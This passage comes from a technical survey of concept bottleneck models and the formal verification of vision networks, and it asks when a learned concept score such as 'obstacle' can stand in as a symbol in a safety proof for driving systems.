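Direct concept labels reveal when two concepts have been swapped, because a swapped score disagrees with its label whenever only one of the two is present. The labels don't control which evidence in the image an encoder uses, as the saliency maps of Margeloiu and colleagues suggested in 2021. Raman and colleagues examined which evidence encoders use with three measures of locality, the property that a concept score depends only on the part of the image that shows the concept.

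Their first measure is the largest change in a concept's score that they can find by altering the input outside that concept's region. They used drawings with a triangle or a square at each of up to eight positions, with the shapes independent of one another. Every encoder learned the concepts perfectly, yet changes elsewhere in the drawing could move a score by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in networks with seven layers. Adding a side channel, which Havasi and colleagues had proposed to counter leakage, left the measure near its maximum of 1 in the deeper networks.

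This result shows how far someone could manipulate the scores. It is weaker evidence about what the encoders normally rely on, because the search could produce patterns unlike any drawing in the dataset. When Raman and colleagues penalised large changes, they still found small changes that moved the scores almost as far.

The second measure is the largest difference in score between two real examples with the same concept label. Training on more combinations of concepts reduced this difference. But the concept's own region can also vary between the two examples, so a difference in score between a blurred triangle and a sharp one would count against the model too. The measure therefore comes closer to measuring the variation in scores that makes leakage possible.

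The third and most direct measure compares how much a concept's score changes when its own region of the image is blacked out with how much it changes when an unrelated concept's region is. On the bird photographs, a standard CBM's scores changed by 0.113 on average when the concept's own region was missing and by 0.107 when the other region was. On everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, where the concepts are objects such as bowls and spoons, the changes were 0.144 and 0.095. In one example, covering a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour. Filling the regions with average colours instead of black led to the same conclusion for the birds. The majority-voted labels for the birds encourage the encoder to use other regions, since an encoder that used only the tail could not reliably predict its colour when the photograph doesn't show it.

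Raman and colleagues also try to bound how accurate an encoder can be without using a concept's own region. Suppose it already knows the other concepts, and $s$ of their values are clues to the missing one. Each clue is right with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and applies to at least a share $\beta$ of the images. The encoder goes through the clues in order and uses the first that applies. According to the theorem, its error is at most

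$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten clues that are each 98% reliable and apply to 30% of images, the bound is $0.02 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.05$, so the encoder would be right about 95% of the time without using the concept itself.

The theorem's proof multiplies the clues' probabilities as if they were independent, an assumption the theorem doesn't state. If all ten clues applied to the same 30% of images, the encoder would have to guess on the remaining 70%, and its error could be far above 5%. The general point still holds, because bird attributes do provide many clues to one another, but the formula can make the problem look worse than it is.

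Using context can be reasonable, as when a person who sees a robin from the front infers the colour of its tail. Raman and colleagues reply that a score based on correlations no longer explains what the model found in the image and becomes less robust when the surroundings change. The second objection matters more for a safety property. In another invented example, an "obstacle" score that relies on the brake lights of cars ahead could be right in almost all ordinary traffic and still miss a tyre on an empty road.

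### Labels from another model

When human labels are unavailable, developers increasingly get labels from a vision-language model, which connects images with text. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with those supplied with three datasets. Each pair of figures in the table gives precision, roughly how often the model's labels are right, then recall, roughly how many of the dataset's labels the model finds.

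| Labelling model | Rendered shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The labels were worst for the rendered shapes, even though colours and shapes are simple concepts. Debole and colleagues suspect that these artificial images were too unlike the models' training data. All three labelling models are small and outdated as of late 2026, so newer ones may well do better, but a CBM trained on such labels still learns to predict what the labelling model labels "pedestrian", including its systematic mistakes.

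Debole and colleagues also measured leakage in the resulting CBMs. They ranked the concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the task label, starting with the weakest. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, they trained one linear classifier on the true labels of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts. The scores of nearly irrelevant concepts should be poor predictors of the task, so any advantage over the true labels suggests leakage. The test averages these advantages, counting negative ones as zero:

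$$\text{LEAK} = \frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \max\big(F_1^{\text{scores}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{labels}}(\ell),\ 0\big), \qquad Z = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} F_1^{\text{labels}}(\ell).$$

Dividing by $Z$ turns the average into a share of the possible improvement. Suppose there are two concepts, and the classifiers trained on true labels reach F1 scores of 0.5 and 0.9. If the classifiers trained on the model's scores reach 0.8 and 0.9, the average advantage is 0.15. The average possible improvement is 0.3, so LEAK is 0.5.

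The results below also include a measure of disentanglement, which is 1 if each score is informative about only one concept and 0 if each score is equally informative about all of them. The task for the faces is to predict the gender recorded in the dataset. LF-CBM learns from CLIP's similarity scores, and VLG-CBM learns from Grounding DINO's labels.

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | LEAK | Disentanglement |
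|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | CBM with human labels | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| Faces | LF-CBM | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Faces | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Birds | CBM with human labels | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| Birds | LF-CBM | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Birds | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

On the birds, LF-CBM had almost no leakage by this test but the worst disentanglement in the table. The CBM with human labels had the best disentanglement, but its LEAK score was ten times as high. A developer choosing between them on leakage alone would pick the model whose scores match their names less well.

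The low LEAK scores on the birds may also be due to the test itself, which compares the model's concept scores with the true labels. Those labels are majority-voted and are enough to identify the species. Concept scores that mix up many concepts can easily be less informative than the labels, and the test then counts them as free of leakage.

Debole and colleagues also measure how well each score ranks images by its own concept, and report an average AUC of 0.25 for LF-CBM on the birds. A value that far below 0.5 would mean that most of the scores rank images backwards. That seems unlikely, so the disentanglement figures are easier to interpret.

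### What agreement with the labels establishes

Concept labels provide evidence of grounding. If a "pedestrian" score matches human labels on 3,000 randomly chosen test scenes without error, the true error rate for such scenes is below 0.1% with about 95% confidence. (At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 correct answers in a row would be $0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$.) This rules out the possibility that the score tracks red lights instead of pedestrians, unless the two almost always occur together.

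The guarantee holds on average over scenes from the same source as the test set. If one kind of scene makes up a share $q$ of these, a score with an overall error rate $e$ can have an error rate as high as $e/q$ on that kind. For example, if a person lies on the road in one scene in 10,000, an encoder can miss every such person and add only 0.01 percentage points to its overall error rate. The 3,000 test scenes would probably include no such scene.

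New combinations of concepts cause the same difficulty. The 112 yes/no bird concepts allow about $5 \times 10^{33}$ combinations, but majority voting leaves at most 200 of them in the dataset, one for each species. Marconato and colleagues point out that a flexible encoder can fit every labelled combination and still be wrong about the others, and that labelling every combination is usually infeasible. Encoding each object separately reduces the problem, because what the encoder learns about an object in one combination carries over to others.

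Agreement with the labels also shows only that the score matches what the annotators meant. In the invented driving dataset, the annotators labeled plastic bags as obstacles. A score that reproduces their labels perfectly is correctly grounded in their sense of "obstacle", but someone writing the rule "stop for every obstacle" may have meant only pedestrians, vehicles and other solid objects. More labels of the same kind would not reveal the difference, so someone has to compare the annotators' instructions with the rule's intended meaning.

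## How do verification methods use learned concepts as predicates?

A computer can check a rule such as "stop for every obstacle" only after someone has defined "obstacle" mathematically. Since 2019, several research groups have used a learned classifier or score as the definition. "There is an obstacle" then becomes "the classifier outputs 1", and the value of the proof depends on how well the classifier's output matches the presence of an obstacle.

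Most of the networks in these studies are not CBMs. The learned predicate appears only in the property to be proved, and the network can use anything in the image to compute its answer. The main risk is therefore a predicate that does not match its concept, more than a label predictor that uses leaked information.

### What a verifier proves

Neural network verification establishes that a property holds for every input in a given set, including inputs that nobody has tested. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) gives the standard form of the problem:

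$$\forall x:\ P(x) \Rightarrow Q(N(x)).$$

Here $N$ is the whole network, $P$ is a condition on the input and $Q$ is a condition on the output. For image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, which *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still uses as its example. For this property, $P$ limits $x$ to images very close to one photograph, and $Q$ requires $N$ to give them the same class as that photograph.

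One common method turns the network into a formula and searches for a counterexample. For example, a network might have a single neuron, $N(x) = \max(0, 2x - 1)$, and inputs between 0 and 1. To prove that the output never exceeds 1, a solver looks for an input in that range with $N(x) > 1$. None exists, so the property holds. If the claim were that the output never exceeds 0.9, the solver would find a counterexample such as $x = 0.97$, where the output is 0.94.

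A real network needs one such formula per neuron. Each neuron of this type can be on or off, so 36 neurons allow up to $2^{36}$, or about 69 billion, combinations. Abstract interpretation avoids checking them one by one. It passes a whole region of inputs through the network and computes a region that must contain all the outputs. That region is often larger than necessary, so the method can fail to prove a property that is true.

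*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) writes specifications in linear real arithmetic, which combines linear expressions with "and", "or" and "not". This language can easily express "pixel 12 is brighter than pixel 13", but a formula for "a stop sign is in view" would have to cover every position, size, angle and lighting of every stop sign. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who could write such a formula would not need machine learning to detect stop signs.

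Dropping the condition and checking all possible images doesn't help. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) always found counterexamples this way. But the counterexamples were images without textures, which experts rejected because they were so unlike anything a camera records.

A trained network can be written as a formula in linear arithmetic, although the formula would be far too long for a person to write by hand. A solver can therefore use a stop-sign detector as the input condition.

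### A classifier for "the road bends right"

Cheng and colleagues studied an Audi network that computes a car's next waypoint and orientation from camera images. They wanted to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left".

A small classifier $h$, trained on images that people labeled, defines the bend. Its inputs are the values of neurons in a late layer of Audi's network. The solver looks for values of those neurons that make $h$ output 1 and make the rest of the network output a suggestion to steer left. It doesn't have to model the earlier layers or the millions of pixels.

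The neurons could take any values, which would make most properties impossible to prove, so Cheng and colleagues limited the search to the ranges that occurred in the training data. If a neuron's values ran from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof covers only that interval. They also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons, since separate ranges allow many combinations that no image produces. While the car is driving, a monitor must warn whenever a value falls outside the limits, because the proof doesn't cover that scene.

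The link to the actual road is an explicit assumption. Cheng and colleagues train $h$ until it makes no mistakes on the training data, then assume that it makes none on any other image either. They call this perfect generalization. They also consider what happens if it fails, using four probabilities that add up to 1:

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| $h$ outputs 1 | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
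| $h$ outputs 0 | $\gamma$ | $1 - \alpha - \beta - \gamma$ |

False alarms, with probability $\beta$, are harmless because they only make the proof cover more scenes than it needs to. The safety claim can fail on missed bends, with probability $\gamma$, because the proof leaves them out. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the claim holds with probability $1 - \gamma$, provided the network behaves safely on any training images of bends that $h$ misses.

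This figure can be very misleading when the property is rare. Suppose the road bends right in 1% of scenes and $\gamma$ is 0.5%, so the guarantee is 99.5%. Of a million scenes, 10,000 contain a right bend and the classifier misses 5,000 of them, so the proof covers only half of the scenes with a right bend. Most of the 99.5% consists of scenes without one, for which the rule requires nothing.

A classifier that always outputs 0 would do almost as well. It misses every bend, so $\gamma$ is 1% and the guarantee is 99%. The proof is also trivial, since no neuron values make $h$ output 1. The share of relevant scenes that the classifier misses is more informative:

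$$\frac{\gamma}{\alpha + \gamma} = \frac{0.005}{0.01} = 50\%.$$

For the constant classifier it is 100%.

The missed scenes may also be the most dangerous ones, because $h$ and the steering output are computed from the same neurons. If faded lane markings make those neurons respond to a bend as they would to a straight road, $h$ outputs 0 and the network steers straight ahead, so the proof leaves out a scene in which the network fails.

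Cheng and colleagues used data from one stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. The proof assumes perfect generalization and holds only while neuron values stay within the monitor's limits. They could not prove the more useful property that the network never suggests steering straight ahead on such a road. They suspect a limitation of the network itself, but the monitor's limits could also be responsible, since they still allow combinations of neuron values that no real image produces.

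For some properties, they couldn't build a usable classifier. When they tried to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes from the late layer, the result was hardly better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained only to output waypoints discards information it doesn't need. This is the opposite of leakage, because the layer contains too little information about the concept.

### A second network as the definition

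Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by training a separate network $g$ that reads the image itself. The stop-sign rule becomes

$$g(x) = \text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; N(x) = \text{decelerate}.$$

They call $g$ a specification network and recommend training it on different data from $N$, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't make the same systematic errors. They suggest that regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks.

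Their tool translates both networks into one formula and passes it to Marabou, a solver that they modified to handle several networks at once. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes that in 2025 VNN-LIB, the field's standard specification language, could still describe only one network at a time.

The formula $\psi$ states that the property holds, and the solver checks whether its negation $\neg\psi$ can be true. As printed, Theorem 1 states that the network has the property if and only if $\neg\psi$ is satisfiable. It should say "unsatisfiable", because an input that satisfies $\neg\psi$ is a counterexample. The explanation elsewhere in the paper is correct, so this appears to be a misprint.

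Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 verification tasks, half on handwritten digits and half on ten classes of German traffic signs. They trained five sets of networks and tested three properties:

| Property | Tasks per dataset | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| If $g$ detects a class, $N$ outputs that class | 50 | counterexamples, one timeout | proved every time |
| If the image resembles the training data, $N$ is confident in its answer | 1,000 | counterexamples | counterexamples |
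| Two networks give nearly the same outputs | 50 | counterexamples | counterexamples |

Only 50 of the 2,200 tasks, about 2%, therefore ended in a proof. Xie and colleagues had not trained the networks to satisfy any of the properties, and they aimed to show that the tool works.

The 50 proofs are surprising because they cover every possible input, including random noise, on which two separately trained networks would not normally agree. Xie and colleagues believe that the low resolution of the images, 16 by 16 pixels, explains the result. The property would also be true if $g$ never detected its class, as with Cheng's constant classifier. A proof of this kind therefore needs to come with the detection rate of $g$ on real signs.

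In the second property, the learned predicate uses an autoencoder $g$, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images from the dataset. The property excludes images with a large reconstruction error, which suggests that they are unlike the training data. Without this condition, the counterexamples for the digits were mostly noise, and Xie and colleagues could not find one that looked close to the original dataset. With it, the counterexamples they show look much more like digits.

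The method's guarantee about stop signs depends on $g$ detecting every stop sign that matters. If both networks miss signs covered in snow, the property can hold for all images while the car drives past every such sign. Training the networks on different data makes shared mistakes less likely, but both datasets may lack snow-covered signs.

Size is another limitation. The traffic-sign networks for the first property had only 36 hidden neurons, and their specification networks had 15. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) places this work among solver-based methods that cannot handle high-dimensional inputs and large networks. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) defines its input conditions as regions of a learned latent space, where a short list of numbers represents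 each image, instead of defining them over pixels. The proof then depends on the chosen region containing the scenes it is supposed to represent.

### Concepts as directions in CLIP

Both methods need labeled images for each new concept. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) use CLIP's text encoder instead. For "metallic", they average the embeddings of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". They measure the strength of the concept in an image as the cosine similarity between this average and the image's embedding.

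The basic predicate in these verification methods compares the strengths of two concepts in an image. For example, "wheels > ears" is true if the image is closer to "wheels" than to "ears". A specification can then require this comparison to be true whenever a classifier predicts "truck".

The classifier they tested was ResNet18, an image network with its own embedding space. They fitted a linear map with a constant offset, $z = Mw + d$, from a ResNet embedding $w$ to the corresponding CLIP embedding $z$. The map explained about 79% of the variance on test images. Comparing two concepts with vectors $q_1$ and $q_2$ then means checking whether

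$$\frac{z \cdot q_1}{\lVert q_1 \rVert} > \frac{z \cdot q_2}{\lVert q_2 \rVert}.$$

The length of $z$ cancels because it appears on both sides, so the condition is linear in $w$. The last layer of the classifier is also linear, and the solver took only seconds for each property. But the proof does not cover how the earlier layers turn an image into $w$.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their verification is "sound only with respect to the interpretation given to the predicates" by this map. They therefore tested the map on RIVAL10, a dataset of 26,000 photographs with ten classes and 18 labelled attributes. They counted an attribute as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images had it. Trucks had six relevant attributes and twelve irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant attribute with each irrelevant one gives 72 comparisons that should be true for trucks, and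 there were 522 across all classes.

For trucks, all the comparisons except those involving "text" were true for a consistently high share of the test images. Results for other classes were similar. Mangal and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the concept scores are high quality.

The test is weaker than that, because it checks whether the scores fit the class, not the individual image. If a "wheels" score only measured how much an image looks like a vehicle, "wheels > ears" would be true for nearly all trucks, including those whose wheels are out of view. Majority voting hides the same kind of mistake in the bird dataset. RIVAL10 has attribute labels for each photograph, so a direct test of the scores was possible.

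For the verification, they kept only comparisons that were true for over 95% of the training images. They checked these comparisons over boxes in the embedding space. A box contains all points whose 512 numbers each lie between the lowest and highest values found in a group of images. They built boxes first from all images the network assigned to a class, then from only the correctly classified ones, and then from smaller groups with similar patterns of neuron activity.

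A box can contain many embeddings that no image produces. For example, if two features always rise and fall together between 0 and 1, the box still includes the point where one is 0 and the other is 1. Mangal and colleagues report that violations were often due to such embeddings. They measured the largest margin by which the wrong concept could outscore the right one in each box, and this margin shrank as the boxes got smaller. In three boxes every property held, but each contained only a single point. They conclude that the properties hold only in small regions, much like local robustness.

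Even a proof over a large region would not show why the network predicts "truck", because "wheels > ears" can be true of every embedding classified as a truck even if the last layer does not use the "wheels" direction. Mangal and colleagues nevertheless describe their properties as showing that the network has the "right" reasons.

Two later papers from overlapping groups take different approaches. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses the same comparisons but doesn't try to prove anything. The method records how often each comparison is true for correctly and incorrectly classified images, then checks which pattern a new image resembles more. This detected wrong answers and deliberately manipulated images with about 80% accuracy. The method can work even when some concept scores are bad, because the scores only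 have to differ between the network's right and wrong answers.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the reasons behind a prediction by removing concepts from an embedding and checking whether the prediction changes. They search for a smallest set of concepts that is enough to preserve the prediction, and a smallest set whose removal changes it. In one example, the concept "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the prediction "ship".

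Proving that "harbour" is enough for the network to predict "ship" requires testing every combination of the other concepts. With 18 concepts in total, that means $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ tests per image. If the network is monotonic, meaning that restoring a concept never changes the prediction away from the original answer, only one test is needed. If the network still predicts "ship" with every concept except "harbour" removed, restoring any of the others cannot change that prediction.

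Canizales and colleagues report experimental support for this assumption, but it has not been proved for the networks. If restoring "wings" changed the prediction from "ship" to "plane", the single test would not detect the change. Removing one concept can also change the strength of others, so the effect may not be due to the named concept alone. The concept names also still come from CLIP's text encoder.

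### Rules that connect several concepts

In *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025) propose searching for violations of rules such as

$$\text{red} \wedge \text{octagonal} \Rightarrow \text{stop sign}.$$

One verification method leaves a traffic-sign network unchanged and trains a simple linear classifier for each concept on one of the network's layers. The choice of layer can differ between concepts, because simple ones such as colours may be easiest to detect in early layers. The method then searches for a small change to an image that stops the network from recognising a stop sign, even though the classifiers still detect "red" and "octagonal".

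An ordinary adversarial attack looks for any small change that makes the network give the wrong answer. It might make the sign look less red to the network, and missing the stop sign would then be consistent with the rule. The new search excludes such cases and looks only for missed stop signs that violate the rule.

A search like this can show that a rule fails near a given image, but unless the search is exhaustive, finding no violation doesn't prove that the rule holds there. The cause of a violation is also unclear, since the network may have failed to combine "red" and "octagonal" correctly, or the concept classifiers may have detected a red octagon that is no longer there. Dankworth and Schwalbe note that concepts are "noisy variables" and expect them to be easier to manipulate than the logic connecting them.

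The 2025 paper contains no experiments. In its successor, *Attack logics, not outputs*, Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) retrained networks on the violations to see whether this makes them rely less on shortcuts. In one dataset, they pasted a small coloured rectangle into each traffic-sign image, with a different rectangle for each class, so that a network could identify the class from the rectangle instead of the sign. As a control, they retrained networks on images changed to satisfy the rules better. The table gives F1 scores on images without adversarial changes.

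| Network | No retraining | Ordinary attacks | Rule violations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.522 | 0.965 | 0.965 | 0.964 |
| M3 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.296 | 0.861 | 0.881 | 0.862 |
| Vision Transformer | 0.132 | 0.926 | 0.939 | 0.925 |
| VGG-16 | 0.689 | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from retraining on altered images of any kind. Retraining on rule violations adds at most two points over retraining on ordinary attacks, and for ResNet-8 the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. On images altered by an ordinary attack, networks retrained on rule violations usually did worse than those retrained on that attack. With the unbiased traffic signs, for example, the Vision Transformer scored 0.689 after retraining on rule violations and 0.866 after retraining on the attack.

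They also tested the idea on a language model that looks for vulnerabilities in code, using five concepts related to memory safety. The model's F1 score rose from 0.569 to 0.587 after retraining on rule violations and fell to 0.423 after ordinary adversarial retraining. The standard deviation between runs was at least 0.04, so only the fall is clearly larger than the variation between runs.

For verification, the more important finding by Dankworth and colleagues is that a network could score highly on rule compliance because its concept classifiers failed. If the classifiers never detect "red" or "octagonal", the rule about stop signs is always true, even if the network recognises only the coloured rectangles. The researchers therefore did not use rule compliance as their main measure.

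Some concept-based models make such rules easy to prove because the rules are part of the model. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (2025) describes a model that learns logical rules connecting concepts and task labels. Standard tools can then prove statements such as "whenever the model predicts black wings, it does not predict white wings or a pigeon". Such a proof covers every image, but it applies only to the predicted concepts. If the model mistakes a pigeon's white wings for black ones, the statement remains true even though the model's answer is wrong.

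### Measuring the error before the proof

Other methods measure how far a learned variable can be from the true value and include that error in the proof. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applies this to networks that estimate quantities such as a vehicle's position from camera or laser data. It treats each estimate as the true value plus an unknown error.

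Bounding the error in a network's position estimate requires test runs in which the true position is known. Suppose there are 99 runs, each with one measured error. Under conformal prediction, the 95th smallest error is an upper bound on the error in a new run with at least 95% probability. The runs must be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them, with the new run included, wouldn't change the probabilities. The network doesn't have to be accurate, since a worse network gets a larger bound.

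The proof then computes every position the vehicle could reach if the error stays within the bound and checks that none is unsafe. The result is a statement such as "with at least 95% probability, the vehicle stays on the track for the whole run".

It is hard to keep the bound small over many steps. A simple way to get 95% confidence over 100 steps is to require 99.95% at each one, but that takes at least 1,999 test runs and gives large bounds, which make the set of reachable positions grow quickly. Because errors depend on the situation (camera images may blur at high speed, for example), Geng and colleagues instead divide the possible states into regions and give each its own bound. For a simulated car on a hill and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this produced much smaller reachable sets than an earlier method with bounds that vary over time.

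Here people have measured the link between the variable and the world, whereas Cheng and colleagues assumed it. The measurement is valid only for conditions like those of the test runs, so runs in dry weather provide no guarantee for snow. The 95% is also an average, like an error rate measured on test scenes, so it can hide a rare kind of run in which the vehicle always fails.

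## When may a proof treat the variable as the symbol "obstacle"?

A proof of "if there is an obstacle, the car brakes" has to connect the road to a learned score and the score to the brakes. Let $O(x)=1$ mean that scene $x$ contains an obstacle, and let $b(x)$ be 1 if the "obstacle" score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The claim then splits into two steps:

$$\text{Grounding:}\quad O(x)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; b(x)=1$$

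$$\text{Rounding:}\quad b(x)=1 \;\Rightarrow\; f(\hat{c}(x))=\text{brake}$$

The rounding step treats all scores on the "yes" side as the same true-or-false symbol. Leakage can make this step invalid, but a verifier can check it because it concerns only the model. The grounding step treats that symbol as a fact about the road, which no calculation on the network alone can establish. This step fails if the score tracks something other than obstacles.

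This split is an original analysis, but parts of it appear in the literature. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) points out that correctness proofs for a vehicle's controller rely heavily on the assumption that perception is perfect, which is the grounding step. In their review of reasoning shortcuts, Marconato and colleagues suggest that this step is easy to overlook because symbols in ordinary logic programs have their named meanings by construction, so people expect the same of learned symbols. They warn that a wrongly grounded "pedestrian" would make this kind of verification untrustworthy.

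### Why checking 0 and 1 is not enough

In the driving model, an empty road scores 0.02, a plastic bag 0.70 and a pedestrian 0.98, and $f$ brakes above 0.85. A proof that treats the score as a symbol checks $f$ only at 0 and 1. The function brakes at 1 and not at 0, so "obstacle implies brake" passes the check. But the annotators labelled bags as obstacles, and the model gives the bag 0.70 and keeps driving, so the rule is false for half of all obstacles. Strictly, the proof covers none of these scenes, because none of the three scores is exactly 0 or 1.

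The rounding step can also fail without leakage. Suppose the encoder gives every obstacle 0.70 and every empty road 0.02, so the score contains nothing beyond the label. An independently trained $f$ is trained only on zeros and ones, so its cut-off could be 0.85, and the car would never brake. A leaky model can satisfy the rule, for example if $f$ uses the leaked information to brake gently at 0.70 and hard at 0.98.

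The proof therefore needs $f$ to brake at every "yes" score, which is different from needing no leakage. Leakage is a threat because putting the cut-off among the "yes" scores can then lower the training loss.

The grounding step can fail even when rounding is exact. For example, a hard "obstacle" score that depends on other cars' brake lights would still miss the tyre on an empty road.

In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) give the closest published test of whether a variable's name is justified. They imagine a person turning knobs that control the properties of a scene while watching the model's variables. The person can name a variable "obstacle" if the other knobs don't affect it and the obstacle knob moves it, on average, in one consistent direction. They show that variables meeting both conditions do not leak.

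The driving score fails this test, because replacing a bag with a pedestrian raises it from 0.70 to 0.98. But passing would not be enough for a safety proof, since "on average" allows misses. A score that is 0.9 for a random 80% of obstacles and 0.1 in all other cases meets both conditions and misses one obstacle in five.

### Three repairs

A developer can repair the proof by checking more scores, changing the model or changing the name. The table shows each repair applied to the driving model.

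| Repair | Result | Agreement with human drivers | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify $f$ on all scores from 0.5 to 1 | "obstacle implies brake" is false at 0.70 | 100% | that every obstacle scores at least 0.5 |
| Cut the score to a bit and retrain $f$ | "obstacle implies brake" holds if $f$ learns to brake at 1 | 75% | that every obstacle gets a 1 |
| Rename scores above 0.85 "pedestrian" | "pedestrian implies brake" holds | 100% | that every pedestrian scores above 0.85; anything about other obstacles |

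Verifying the whole range usually takes little compute, because $f$ reads a short list of scores instead of millions of pixels. In this model, the check finds the fault, so the developer has to change $f$ or give up the rule. The check also allows harmless uses of leakage, such as braking harder for pedestrians. With many concepts, the solver has to let the other scores vary too. It may then report combinations of scores that no image produces, as happened with the boxes of embeddings that Mangal and colleagues checked.

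Reducing the score to a single bit lowers accuracy by 25 points. Bags and pedestrians both become 1, so an $f$ that brakes at 1 matches human drivers on empty roads (half of the scenes) and for pedestrians (a quarter), but not for bags. An $f$ that never brakes also gets 75%, because it matches them on empty roads and for bags. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't distinguish the two, and if bags were slightly more common than pedestrians, retraining for accuracy would favour never braking. The developer has to build the rule into the training or check it afterwards. Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable, because the human drivers in the data don't brake for bags, so a model that obeys the rule can't match them perfectly.

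Once $f$ receives only a bit, checking 0 and 1 covers every possible score, and the rounding step is exact. But the grounding step can then fail instead. If the developer also retrains the encoder on the task loss, the encoder can get back to 100% by giving every bag a 0. The proof about $f$ remains valid, but the car still ignores bags. Keeping the encoder fixed, or training it only on concept labels, stops the task loss from pushing it toward this solution.

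Renaming keeps the model and its accuracy, but the new proof is trivial because $f$ already brakes when the score is above 0.85. The proof covers pedestrians only if they score above 0.85. The annotators never labelled pedestrians separately, so checking this requires new labels. A child in a dark coat might score 0.80. The renamed rule also doesn't require the car to brake for a fallen tree.

### What the grounding step needs

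Verification cannot establish the grounding step, but measurement can limit how often it fails. If someone has proved the rounding step, the share of obstacles for which the car doesn't brake is at most the miss rate

$$m = P\big(b(x)=0 \mid O(x)=1\big).$$

This rate is measured only on scenes with an obstacle, so showing that $m$ is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such test scenes without an error. If obstacles appear in 1% of scenes, a random sample needs about 300,000 scenes to include that many.

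Badithela and colleagues use error rates like these, one for each true class, to calculate how often a car obeys its rules. In their example, a controller synthesised to meet the specification must stop the car beside a pedestrian on the pavement. Their invented classifier recognises a pedestrian 10 times out of 15. In the best case, the car moves at most one cell of road per step, so it can stop in a single step. Whether it stops in the right place then depends on one classification, so it succeeds about two times in three even though its controller is correct.

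A low miss rate is not sufficient either. A score that is always 1 never misses an obstacle, but a car that stops for obstacles would never move. Badithela and colleagues found a milder case of this, in which a classifier that caught more pedestrians also made the car stop more often when no pedestrian was there.

A miss rate also needs a stated distribution of scenes. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of obstacles by day and 2% at night. If a tenth of the obstacles appear at night, the overall rate is 0.29%, and if half do, it is 1.05%. Xie and colleagues would like to limit verification to inputs from the distribution the network will face, but they note that this is very hard to express mathematically. In practice, someone has to describe the roads, weather and speeds the rate applies to.

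*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* assigns a separate share of the permitted risk to conditions in which detection is unreliable.

If the total limit is 1% and dense fog makes up 0.4% of driving, misses in all other conditions may cause failures in at most 0.6% of cases. This works only if someone knows how common dense fog is.

The evidence should also be independent of the training labels. If the same annotators or the same vision-language model labelled both the training and the test scenes, the test labels contain the same mistakes. Better evidence could come from a different sensor, or from staged tests with known objects placed on the road. Xie and colleagues advise training specification networks on separate data for the same reason.

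Finally, errors must not cluster where they matter. Suppose a detector misses an obstacle in 10% of video frames, and the car brakes in time if the detector finds the obstacle in at least one of five frames. The detector misses it in all five once in 100,000 approaches if the misses are independent, but once in ten if whatever hides the obstacle in one frame hides it in all of them. The calculation by Badithela and colleagues multiplies the error probabilities of successive steps, so it assumes independence. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) warns against this assumption, because a hazard that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next.

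*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested one vehicle following another. Detecting the vehicle ahead more often reduced collisions only until the detection rate reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more.

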